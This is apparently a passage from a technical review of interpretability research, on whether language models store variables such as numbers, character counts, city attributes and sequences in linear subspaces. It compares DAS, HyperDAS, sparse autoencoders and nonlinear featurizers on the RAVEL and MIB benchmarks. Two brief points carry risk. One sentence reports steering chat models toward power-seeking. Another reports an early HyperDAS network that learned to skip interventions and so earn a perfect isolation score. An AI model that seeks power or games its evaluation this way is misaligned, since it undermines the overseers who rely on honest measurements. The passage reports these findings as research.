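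The helix's lead on addition does not show that a nonlinear method beat a linear one, because the nine principal components need not be the dimensions that the model uses for addition. The helix's dimensions span a linear subspace, which a method that searches by causal effect could find. In Feucht and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, DAS found the sum this way but was much less successful with the two numbers being added.

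### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a decimal version of the clock algorithm. To add 14 and 28, the algorithm adds their angles on each circle. On the circle of period 10, the angles are 144° and 288°, which sum to 432°, or one full turn plus 72°, the position of 2. On the circle of period 100, they are 50.4° and 100.8°, which sum to 151.2°, the position of 42. The algorithm gives the correct sum without a separate carry variable of the kind that MIB tests for.

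In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they divide the process into four steps.

1. The token of each number holds that number's helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. (An attention head is a component that moves information from one token to another.)
3. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs of layers 19 to 27, with some help from attention heads, turn that helix into an answer.

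The evidence for this division comes from restoring components one group at a time. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for about 84% of the heads' total effect. Eleven of these carried the helices of the inputs, five carried the helix of the sum, and four carried a mixture. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark then replaced the inputs of these neurons with fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, and the model kept roughly three quarters of its performance.

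Adding angles, the middle step of the process, requires multiplying sines and cosines, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate a part of the model that does this. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. They suspect that Llama's different type of MLP leads it to use a modified algorithm.

A model could in principle add using only the straight part of the helix. A line fitted to GPT-J's number activations matched them almost perfectly ($R^2=0.997$), but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. A small error along the line is enough to turn 41 into 42, whereas the helix's circles keep neighbouring numbers well apart.

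A single direction may be enough for rougher judgements, such as comparing two magnitudes. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), changing the activation along one direction at layer 5 during this task shifted the output probability by 0.028, about four times as much as changing it along a random direction.

### A separate circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, proposed that models store each decimal digit on its own circle. They suspected this because most of the errors Llama 3 8B makes when adding seven numbers are exact multiples of 10 or 100. A model that stored only a slightly noisy total would more often be off by one or two.

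Probes trained to read each digit from the activation as a point on a circle recovered every digit of a number in 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, but Llama's has one token for every number up to 999, so Llama's input doesn't mark the separate digits. Probes for most other bases rarely exceeded 20% accuracy, and a probe that read the whole number as a point on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time.

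The intervention was less successful. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375+0=" and flipped the activation to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10 and turn 375 into 325, for example. The model gave the intended number in only 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit. About half of the results were close, for example with the digit off by one. An intervention that treated the number as a position on a line succeeded less than 1% of the time, so the digit circles have some effect. But Levy and Geva accept that the model may also represent the number in other ways.

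If the helix account is right, changing a number's last digit by editing only the circle of period 10 leaves the activation inconsistent. For example, changing the last digit from 4 to 9 should also make the number odd, but this edit leaves the circle of period 2 in the position for even numbers.

For two-digit numbers, the accounts differ mainly on the tens digit. If the tens digit has its own circle, all the numbers from 10 to 19 are at 36° and 20 is at 72°. On the helix's circle of period 100, 19 is at 68.4°, almost next to 20. Rotating the period-100 circle back by 16.2° puts every number within 16.2° of the position for its tens digit, and rounding to the nearest of ten positions tolerates errors of up to 18°. Without noise, a digit probe would therefore score perfectly on either arrangement, which makes the two hard to tell apart with a probe.

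The pattern of errors is not conclusive either. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong answers to addition prompts are off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this to the last step of the clock algorithm, in which neurons with a period of 10 also boost the answers 10 above and 10 below the right one. Failed carries could also explain these errors, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units digits added up to more than 10.

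An exchange could distinguish the accounts. Suppose the base is 19, the source is 30, and only the subspace for the units digit is exchanged. If each digit has its own circle, the result is 10. If numbers lie on a helix, the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 now indicate a number ending in 0, while the line and the circle of period 100 still indicate a number near 19. The best fit is 20, so the tens digit changes too.

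Whether a linear subspace is enough therefore depends on which variable a benchmark tests. The whole number is easy to swap under either account. If Levy and Geva are right, each of the two digits has its own subspace, but on a pure helix the digits would share the line and the largest circle.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

Many texts, such as old emails and court rulings, have line breaks at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists only of tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) investigates how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42 and the next word would add ten, so the model correctly breaks the line.

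Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a winding curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. The model therefore does not store the count along one direction, even though a linear probe could predict it from early activations with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A dictionary trained without labels, similar to a sparse autoencoder, divided the curve among ten features, each of which responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55.

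The curve lies in a six-dimensional linear subspace, and the experimenters could change the count by intervening only in that subspace. They subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, which changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the subspace greatly harmed the prediction of line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. This ablation test is a rough counterpart to RAVEL's Iso score, and on this evidence DAS with six dimensions should be able to isolate the count.

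A fitted shape can capture less than the subspace does. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examined the same kind of curve in another model. Removing only the three dimensions of a fitted helix had little effect for narrow lines but did more damage as the lines got wider.

Gurnee and colleagues had trouble finding the mechanism with probes and patching because they first looked for a mixture of the current position and the line width, not because of the curve. The model represents position and width cleanly and separately. A method may fail on a benchmark for the same reason if the causal model includes a variable that the language model never computes.

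### Why the count is curved

The curve helps the model compare the current count with the width of the line. At each line-break token, a second curve represents the length of the line that just ended. An attention head compares the two by applying one matrix to the current token's activation and another to the earlier line-break token's, then taking the dot product of the results. The larger the dot product, the more the current token attends to the line-break token.

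In a simplified version with two circles, a current count $i$ is at the angle $\theta i$, and a line width $k$ is at $\theta k$. If the head rotates the first circle by $\theta\delta$, the score is

$$\text{score}(i,k)=\cos\big(\theta\,(i+\delta-k)\big).$$

The score is largest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain, whatever the line width. With $\delta=8$, the head's score peaks at 42 characters in a 50-character line and at 72 in an 80-character line. If both counts lay on straight lines, the score would be proportional to $i\times k$, so it would grow with the count and never peak near the end of a line.

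Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that work like this. Before the rotation, the directions for equal counts and widths are weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. After it, each count is almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width. The model uses several such heads with different offsets because one is not precise enough. One head gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, and the others resolve the ambiguity. The heads' outputs add up to a curve that represents the number of characters remaining, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variation.

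In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

The other reason for the curve is precision, as with addition. To keep 150 counts distinguishable on a line, the activation for 150 would have to be much larger than the activation for 1. A winding curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while keeping all the activations about the same size. On a simple circle with $\theta=2°$, however, the score above would fall only from 1 to 0.72 as the count dropped from 42 to 20. With more dimensions, the curve can bend more sharply and so distinguish counts more finely.

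### Sequences stored at different magnitudes

In all the cases so far, the values of a variable have different positions in a small subspace. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a different kind of code in gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single list of numbers, its hidden state. The researchers trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols, chosen at random from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. Networks with a hidden state of only 48 or 64 numbers did this with 95 to 97% accuracy.

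The small networks use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs, and store its position in the size of its contribution. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the largest contribution to get at the next. A network would need nearly 300 directions to give every symbol in every position its own.

The principle is easiest to see with two symbols and two positions. Let A be the vector (1, 0) and B the vector (0, 1), and let the second position have 0.4 times the weight of the first, the factor Csordás and colleagues use in their own toy model. The hidden state is then $h=x_1+0.4\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the vectors at the two positions, which gives four possible states.

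| Sequence | Hidden state | Second coordinate minus first |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.4, 0) | −1.4 |
| AB | (1, 0.4) | −0.6 |
| BA | (0.4, 1) | 0.6 |
| BB | (0, 1.4) | 1.4 |

To read a state, the network outputs the symbol with the larger coordinate, subtracts that symbol's vector, and repeats. From (1, 0.4) it outputs A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.4), so it outputs B next. This also works for longer sequences if the factor is below 0.5, because the combined contribution of all later symbols is then smaller than that of the current one.

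Now suppose a linear method has to exchange the first symbol and leave the second alone. The four states lie on one line, so the source differs from the base only in how far along that line it is. Any linear exchange moves the base by some fixed fraction $\lambda$ of that difference. (It may also move the state sideways, but that changes both coordinates equally and does not affect the reading.)

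- With AA as the base and BA as the source, the result should be BA. The exchange moves the difference between the coordinates from −1.4 to $-1.4+2\lambda$. The network reads BA only if this is between 0 and 1, so $\lambda$ must be between 0.7 and 1.2.
- With AA as the base and AB as the source, the first symbols are the same, so the result should still be AA. The exchange moves the difference to $-1.4+0.8\lambda$. The network reads AA only if this is below −1, so $\lambda$ must be below 0.5.

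No value of $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions. This holds for every subspace, whether the method uses a rotation or any other linear map. The hidden state is a sum of one term per position, but the two terms lie in the same subspace, so the separation condition given earlier fails.

A nonlinear method can edit the sequence by first reading it through peeling, then correcting the layer for the symbol being changed. To change the first symbol of AB to B, it adds B − A at full size, which gives (0, 1.4), the state for BB. To change the second symbol of AB to A, it adds A − B at 0.4 of full size, which gives (1.4, 0), the state for AA.

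The onion representation also illustrates the difference between linear representation and linear accessibility. Each symbol adds a fixed vector for its position, so the network encodes the sequence linearly, but no linear function can recover the second symbol. The representation also violates Olah's rule that scaling a feature should change its intensity, not its meaning, because a smaller vector for A represents an A in a later position.

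### How linear and onion interventions scored

Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses on the trained GRUs. Under the first, each position has its own linear subspace. They looked for these subspaces with a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to give each position. Under the second, the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring symbols. The third is the onion. To replace the symbol $i_j$ in position $j$ with $\hat{\imath}_j$, the onion intervention adds the difference between two learned symbol vectors, scaled for that position:

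$$h'=h+s_j\odot\big(E[\hat{\imath}_j]-E[i_j]\big),\qquad s_j=g\,\gamma^{\,j}+\beta j+b$$

Here $E$ holds the symbol vectors, $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned. The table gives the share of interventions after which the network produced the whole intended sequence.

| Size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
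| Linear, single positions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The first row is a somewhat harder test than the other two because it exchanges about half the positions at once, while they change a single symbol. The second and third rows are closer in difficulty, but their results still differ by more than 80 points in the smallest networks.

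To test whether DAS works poorly on small networks, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. These networks cannot use an onion representation, since peeling requires knowing which symbol came last. In the version with 64 numbers, the linear intervention on pairs succeeded 95% of the time and the onion intervention 41%. DAS can therefore find linear subspaces in a network of this size when they exist.

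The networks' gates fit the same explanation. In a small GRU, all the gates that let in new input close gradually over the sequence, so each symbol is stored more weakly than the one before. In a large GRU, groups of gates close sharply at different positions, which reserves separate dimensions for each position.

The onion intervention also worked 94% of the time in the largest networks (right-hand side of the table), where linear subspaces exist and give a perfect score. Its success alone therefore does not show that a network uses an onion representation. The evidence that the small networks use one depends just as much on the failure of the linear interventions.

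### Whether pretrained language models do anything similar

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues stated that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable nonlinearly. A counterexample would need an intervention showing that a pretrained language model uses the variable, and a nonlinear featurizer that isolates the variable when no linear subspace can.

Many published counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis do not meet the third condition. The September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists circles for days and months, spirals for numbers and the periodic table, and the onion. Of these, only the onion rules out a multidimensional linear subspace by construction, and the survey lists it only for GRUs. The circles and spirals rule out only a single direction, as do the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were published two months after the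 statement by Geiger and colleagues.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) steered two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, towards behaviours such as seeking power. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they moved the activation along a curve found with a nonlinear form of principal component analysis, and this usually worked better. But they compared the curve with a single direction, not with a subspace of several dimensions. They also pushed a behaviour up or down rather than exchanging the value of a variable between prompts, so the result doesn't meet the second condition in the required sense, or the third.

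Position in the text is the most natural place to look for an onion representation in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested whether certain attention heads encode a token's position in the size of their output. It found that they mostly don't, since size correlated only weakly with position (at most 0.31). The heads instead wrote position as a smooth curve in two fixed dimensions. This result covers only one group of heads, but it suggests another code that a linear subspace can capture.

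Transformers also have less need for an onion than GRUs do, because a GRU has to fit the whole sequence into one hidden state, while a transformer can look back at earlier tokens. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained both kinds of network to produce as many tokens as they had just seen. The recurrent networks kept a running count, while the small transformers mostly recomputed the count from the earlier tokens at every step. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large models might still need onions because they have to fit an enormous number of features into a limited residual stream, but did not test this.

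A failure of DAS alone would not establish a new case of nonlinear coding. Grant and colleagues found that rotations sometimes failed to align their networks with a simple counting algorithm, so they allowed general linear maps. A nonlinear code becomes a likely explanation only if those maps fail too. The board in the Othello network also looked nonlinear until someone tried "mine" and "yours" as the labels.

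The statement by Geiger and colleagues therefore still seems to hold at the end of 2026, though few experiments have been designed to refute it. The most promising candidates for a counterexample are pairs of variables that share a small subspace, rather than single variables with an unusual shape. One such pair discussed earlier is the day and the model's confidence about it, and another is the mean and spread of a list of numbers. Either pair would be a counterexample if exchanges showed that the model reads both variables from the shared dimensions and holds no separate copy of either elsewhere.

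## Attributes that share the same dimensions: country and language, latitude and longitude

Two more pairs of attributes, both from RAVEL, may each share a small subspace. In their 2024 experiments on Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues could not cleanly change a city's country without also changing its language, or its latitude without also changing its longitude. The cause may be their methods, how the model stores these facts, or how the facts are related in the world.

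### The scores on Llama2-7B

The table gives each method's Disentangle score, averaged over the five entity types. The adversarial probe learns the subspace whose removal most damages a linear classifier for the attribute. Multi-task masking is binary masking with the same penalty for side effects that multi-task DAS adds to DAS.

| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompt templates |
|---|---|---|
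| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary masking | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task masking | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A method that changes nothing scores about 50%. On unseen entities, only the four methods that train on interventions (the two masking methods and the two versions of DAS) scored higher.

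As mentioned earlier, larger features generally raise Cause and lower Iso, and this trade-off underlies the averages. Huang and colleagues tested sizes from about 1% to about half of the dimensions. For most attributes, DAS got its best overall scores with large subspaces, such as 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most two perpendicular subspaces of 2,048, so at that size the six city attributes have to share dimensions.

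Training with the penalty for side effects shifts the balance towards Iso, as the scores for unseen cities show.

| Attribute | DAS, Cause | DAS, Iso | Multi-task DAS, Cause | Multi-task DAS, Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
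| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

The penalty raised Iso by 22 to 53 points and lowered Cause by 11 to 22. The effect on language was larger with unseen prompt templates, where Iso rose from 27.7% to 90.3% and Cause fell from 54.0% to 20.0%.

Separation also improved with depth. For country, multi-task DAS had a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 onwards, while its Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. Subspaces from earlier layers did not generalise to unseen cities.

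Huang and colleagues then checked which other attributes changed along with the target. Intervening on the subspace that DAS found for country also changed the language, and vice versa. The same happened with latitude and longitude. Multi-task DAS reduced these side effects but could not fully separate the attributes in either pair, although it did separate language from continent. The same pairs were hard to separate for all five supervised methods (every method in the first table except the whole activation, PCA and the sparse autoencoder).

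Some other side effects have a simpler cause. Exchanging the DAS subspace found for continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time, but most time zone answers begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai".

### How much of the score the hard pairs explain

Each Iso score is an average over the five other attributes, so a complete failure on one pair lowers it only a little. Suppose a subspace always changed latitude and longitude together and changed no other attribute. For latitude, it would score 100% on Cause and 80% on Iso, which gives a Disentangle score of 90%. If longitude behaved the same way and the other four attributes separated perfectly, the average Iso score for cities would still be 93.3%.

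The DAS subspace for latitude was much less selective than that. Its Iso score of 52.7% means it disturbed the other attributes in 47.3% of exchanges on average. Even if it disturbed longitude every time, it must also have disturbed the remaining four in about 34% of exchanges on average. It had therefore captured a good deal of the model's information about the city, not just its latitude and longitude.

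Multi-task DAS has the opposite problem. Its Iso score of 91.4% for latitude means that it disturbed longitude in at most 43% of exchanges, but it changed latitude correctly in fewer than half. Most of its shortfall on latitude comes from failing to change the latitude at all. The hard pairs are difficult to separate, but that explains only part of the gap between these scores and 100%.

### Four explanations

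The language spoken in a city may follow from the country it is in. In an example of a successful exchange from Karvonen and colleagues, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. A model that now treats Paris as a Japanese city might reasonably answer "Japanese" instead, and Huang and colleagues describe such ripple effects as seemingly unavoidable. The benchmarks count "Japanese" as an error. In the causal model that Mueller and colleagues use for MIB, country, continent and language are separate variables, and none of them affects another.

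*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts causally separable if intervening on one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. By this definition, country and language are arguably not separable even outside the model. If this dependence is the explanation, the effect should run mostly one way. Changing the country should change the language, but it should be possible to change the language without changing the country. DAS found effects in both directions, which seems to count against this explanation but is not decisive, because a method searching for language can succeed by finding the country.

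Alternatively, the model may store a single fact, such as the country or the place on the map, and work out both attributes from it when a prompt requires them. In that case, no linear or nonlinear featurizer at that token and layer could give the model a combination that no value of that fact yields, such as Japan with French.

The model may also store both attributes in a way that only a nonlinear map can separate, like the angle and radius in the polar example. A nonlinear featurizer should then separate them on unseen cities where every linear one fails. "Joint encoding" covers both this case and the single stored fact, because in both cases no linear subspace can be used to change one attribute without changing the other.

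Finally, the information may lie somewhere Huang and colleagues didn't search. They looked only at the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, and they acknowledge that attributes may be spread over several tokens or layers. If so, linear methods should do better when applied to more tokens or layers.

The five supervised methods agree, so it is unlikely that these pairs are hard only because of one training objective. The attributes could still be encoded nonlinearly, because all five methods exchange either a linear subspace or a subset of the original coordinates. There could also be a better location at another token, since all five methods searched the same one. The improvement with depth is also ambiguous, because Iso should rise between layers 8 and 16 if the model computes the language from the country in those layers or if it gradually moves jointly encoded attributes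 into separate subspaces.

### Reading a coordinate and changing it alone

Latitude and longitude are a cleaner test case than country and language, because neither coordinate determines the other. Huang and colleagues chose them as a weakly correlated pair whose answers are both numbers. The shared format alone probably doesn't explain the side effects, which they measured by how often the longitude answer changed to the source city's longitude. A mix-up between the two numbers would more likely produce the source city's latitude.

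Latitude and longitude can also both be read from the same model. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B's activations for about 40,000 places around the world. At 60% of the model's depth, the probes predicted the coordinates of unseen places with an $R^2$ of 0.881. Nonlinear probes scored only slightly higher, at 0.897.

Being able to read latitude with a linear probe does not guarantee that a linear method can change latitude alone. Gurnee and Tegmark stress that a model may not use a coordinate that a probe can read, and they give an example. Suppose a model stores only the country, with a separate direction for each. A linear probe can still predict latitude fairly accurately by adding up these directions, each weighted by its country's latitude, even though the model has never represented latitude.

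The same model shows why reading differs from changing. Take two countries, France (46°N, 2°E) and Japan (36°N, 138°E), and write $f$ and $j$ for the activation's positions along their directions. A French city is at $f=1$, $j=0$. The probes are

$$\text{latitude}=46f+36j,\qquad \text{longitude}=2f+138j,$$

and both are exactly right for both countries. An invertible linear featurizer can use these two readings as its coordinates. If the base is French and the source is Japanese, exchanging latitude alone should give 36°N, 2°E. The only activation with those readings is $f=0.78$, $j=0.003$. The probes place it in northern Algeria, but the rest of the model receives only a somewhat weaker signal for France, so it would probably still give the latitude as 46.

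Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether Llama-2 works like this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location, so random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-7B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the country was left out. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model has learned geography beyond a list of countries. They could not rule out that the model uses a hierarchy of regions that doesn't follow national borders.

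Precision is another problem, because RAVEL accepts an answer only if it is within 2° of the correct one. An $R^2$ of 0.881 leaves a typical error of about a third of the coordinate's spread, or 7° for latitudes with a standard deviation of 20°. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers at layer 7 to predict the answer itself (or its first token). For unseen cities, the classifiers got 18% of latitudes and 13% of longitudes right, compared with 78% of countries. These figures are compatible with the good regression results, since the classifiers treat 41 and 42 as unrelated labels and layer 7 is early in the model. However, they suggest that the part of the activation a regression reads may be too coarse to supply the exact number when that part is exchanged.

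Coordinates can be partly readable even from word vectors that no language model produced. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports an $R^2$ of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it occurs with. Removing the subspace of country names reduced the signal more than any other removal, but most of it remained. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), linear probes predicted the coordinates of street intersections in Manhattan from a trained transformer with an $R^2$ of 0.988, and still reached about 0.5 when the same network had random weights. The paper does not show that the trained network uses these coordinates.

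A good linear probe for each coordinate also doesn't mean that the model stores the two coordinates separately. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) searches for the smooth functions of latitude and longitude that a linear readout can predict best, rather than fixing either coordinate as the target in advance. For 17,381 places in the United States, again in Llama-2-7B, the readout predicted the best function better than either coordinate. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, many of the leading 32 were each concentrated on a single state.

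The model therefore seems to organise places at least partly by region at layer 16, where Modell fitted the rotated functions and Huang and colleagues ran their exchanges for cities. Exchanging a region changes both latitude and longitude, which favours joint encoding, but Modell tested the effect of changing activations only for dates. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides similarly limited evidence. It found a feature group in Mistral 7B that responds to the names of cities, countries and continents, which suggests shared storage for geography but does not show that the group holds the country of a given city.

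An experiment that changes latitude and longitude together cannot show whether latitude can change alone. *More than Correlation* (2023) proposes moving the activation for Tokyo towards the latitude and longitude of Buenos Aires, then checking whether a classifier now places the city in Argentina. A positive result would show only that the coordinates, or something tied to them, influence the predicted country.

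Even if the model uses both coordinates, their directions may overlap, so that changing one would also change the other, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. A more general linear map could compensate for this, but none of the five supervised methods on RAVEL could, because they all swap coordinates along perpendicular directions.

### Searching more tokens and more flexible subspaces

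The explanation that the information lies elsewhere has been tested most directly. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to select where to intervene in Llama3-8B. This network takes as input a description of the attribute, such as "the country of a city", and the model's activations for both prompts. It then selects which tokens to pair and constructs a 128-dimensional subspace to exchange between them. The baseline, multi-task DAS, always intervened on the last token of the entity's name.

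HyperDAS raised the average Disentangle score across the five entity types from 76.0% to 84.7%. The table shows the scores for cities. In the restricted version, the network constructs the subspace without using the model's activations, though it still compares them when choosing tokens. The symmetric version must treat the base and source alike when choosing tokens.

| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
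|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 55.8 | 77.9 | 66.9 |
| HyperDAS, restricted | 68.2 | 83.9 | 76.1 |
| HyperDAS | 70.8 | 93.9 | 82.4 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | 76.9 | 90.9 | 83.9 |

This appears to support the idea that Huang and colleagues searched too few tokens. The standard version of HyperDAS selected more than one token 53% of the time. For cities with three-token names, it usually took the value from the source's last token and inserted it at the base's second-to-last token.

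But the symmetric version mostly chose the last token in both prompts, as multi-task DAS does, and still did slightly better on cities than the standard version, though it averaged only 76.9% over all five types of entity. The choice of token therefore cannot fully explain the improvement on cities. The subspace matters too, because HyperDAS can construct a different one for every pair of prompts. Each exchange is linear, but the subspace depends nonlinearly on the activations. Removing that dependence lowered Iso by 10 points. This could mean that no single subspace isolates an attribute for every city, as one would expect of a nonlinear encoding, or that the network learned to exploit the test.

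Sun and colleagues take that second possibility seriously. In an early version, the network received as input the part of the base prompt that showed which attribute was being asked about, and it learned to skip the intervention whenever that attribute was not the target. This gives a perfect Iso score without locating any attribute. They hid that part of the prompt to prevent this. They also added a penalty against blending many tokens, but they still warn that powerful supervised methods can produce false positives.

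The improvement also doesn't show that HyperDAS separated the hard pairs. Its average Iso score of 93.9% is almost exactly what it would get if it always changed latitude and longitude together and made no other mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that it constructs highly similar subspaces for the two coordinates, although the subspaces for the city attributes are all somewhat similar. Latitude and longitude may therefore still be inseparable in Llama3-8B.

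### Isolation at the expense of the target

More recent evidence suggests that multi-task training can isolate language by weakening the intervention's effect on language itself. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained multi-task DAS to isolate language in Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting subspace had an interchange intervention accuracy of only 14.3% on held-out data. To find out where it failed, they tested pairs of inputs and found that exchanging the subspace values worked in both directions for only about 10% of pairs.

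The connected inputs formed clear groups. Exchanges succeeded about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities, but mostly failed between cities with different languages. Li and colleagues conclude that the method isolated language from other attributes only by collapsing the representation of language into a few coarse clusters.

The 98% figure is weak evidence that the subspace holds the language. Exchanging the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so an exchange that had no effect would pass. The failures between cities with different languages are more informative, and they are consistent with the drop in Cause from 54.0% to 20.0% that Huang and colleagues found for language on unseen prompt templates.

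One would expect such a collapse if language and country were jointly encoded and the method had to give up one of its two aims. It would also happen if the model inferred the language from the country, because the benchmark penalises the side effect in either case. Cities that share a country but not a language could help to distinguish these explanations. If the model derives the language from the country alone, exchanging the country between Zurich and Geneva changes nothing, and the difference between German and French must come from somewhere else in the activation. A method that could exchange this difference would have found a representation of language separate from country.

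Whether only a nonlinear map can separate latitude from longitude is still largely untested. Arad and colleagues describe nonlinear featurizers from the 2025 shared task, but these were tested only on the three city attributes that MIB keeps, which include country and language but not latitude or longitude.

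## How sparse autoencoders and nonlinear featurizers score

Researchers have tested few methods with a nonlinear component on RAVEL or MIB. Sparse autoencoders have the most results, and they score poorly. Two entries to the 2025 shared task added nonlinear layers to DAS and beat plain DAS by a wide margin on city attributes. However, it is unclear how much of either entry was still nonlinear when the benchmark ran.

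### SAE features against raw dimensions

For MIB, Mueller and colleagues used the published SAE collections GemmaScope and LlamaScope, with a trained mask to select the features. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for city attributes at each method's best layer.

| Method | Gemma-2, continent | Gemma-2, country | Gemma-2, language | Llama-3.1, continent | Llama-3.1, country | Llama-3.1, language |
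|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Mask on raw dimensions | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask on principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Mask on SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

SAE features score one point higher than raw dimensions in two columns and 2 to 9 points lower in the other four. The results are similar on the multiple-choice tasks. For the position of the correct option, the mask on SAE features scores lower than swapping the whole activation.

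| Task and model | Mask on raw dimensions | Mask on SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object colours, Gemma-2 | 84 | 65 | 77 |
| Object colours, Llama-3.1 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Science questions, Gemma-2 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Science questions, Llama-3.1 | 82 | 67 | 72 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than raw dimensions as units for locating a known variable. The comparison is reasonably fair, because both methods use the labels only to learn the mask. DAS also uses the labels to build the subspace, so its lead over SAEs is weak evidence about whether concepts are linear.

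Training on the model's outputs can also inflate a score. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examined CausalGym, where DAS typically had two to three times the measured effect of swapping the whole activation. The whole-activation swap already copies everything the source has at that location, so the extra effect cannot come from additional information about the concept. DAS beat the whole-activation swap in only the two smallest of nine models once the paper subtracted each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels. RAVEL and MIB are less exposed to this problem because they score only whether the model outputs the right token, so making that token more likely than it needs to be doesn't raise the score.

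### One curve, many dictionary vectors

One possible reason for the low scores is that SAEs break curved concepts into pieces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study this with a simple model of activations. Each active concept $i$ contributes one point $m_i$ from its own curve or surface, and a function $f_i$ places that point in activation space:

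$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Only a few concepts, the set $S$, are active at once. If every curve is a straight ray, the model reduces to the usual one direction per concept. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks follow the model exactly.

Suppose a curve occupies $k$ dimensions. In their terms, an SAE captures the curve if a single fixed group $S^*$ of at most $k$ dictionary vectors reconstructs every point $x_m$ on it to within a small error:

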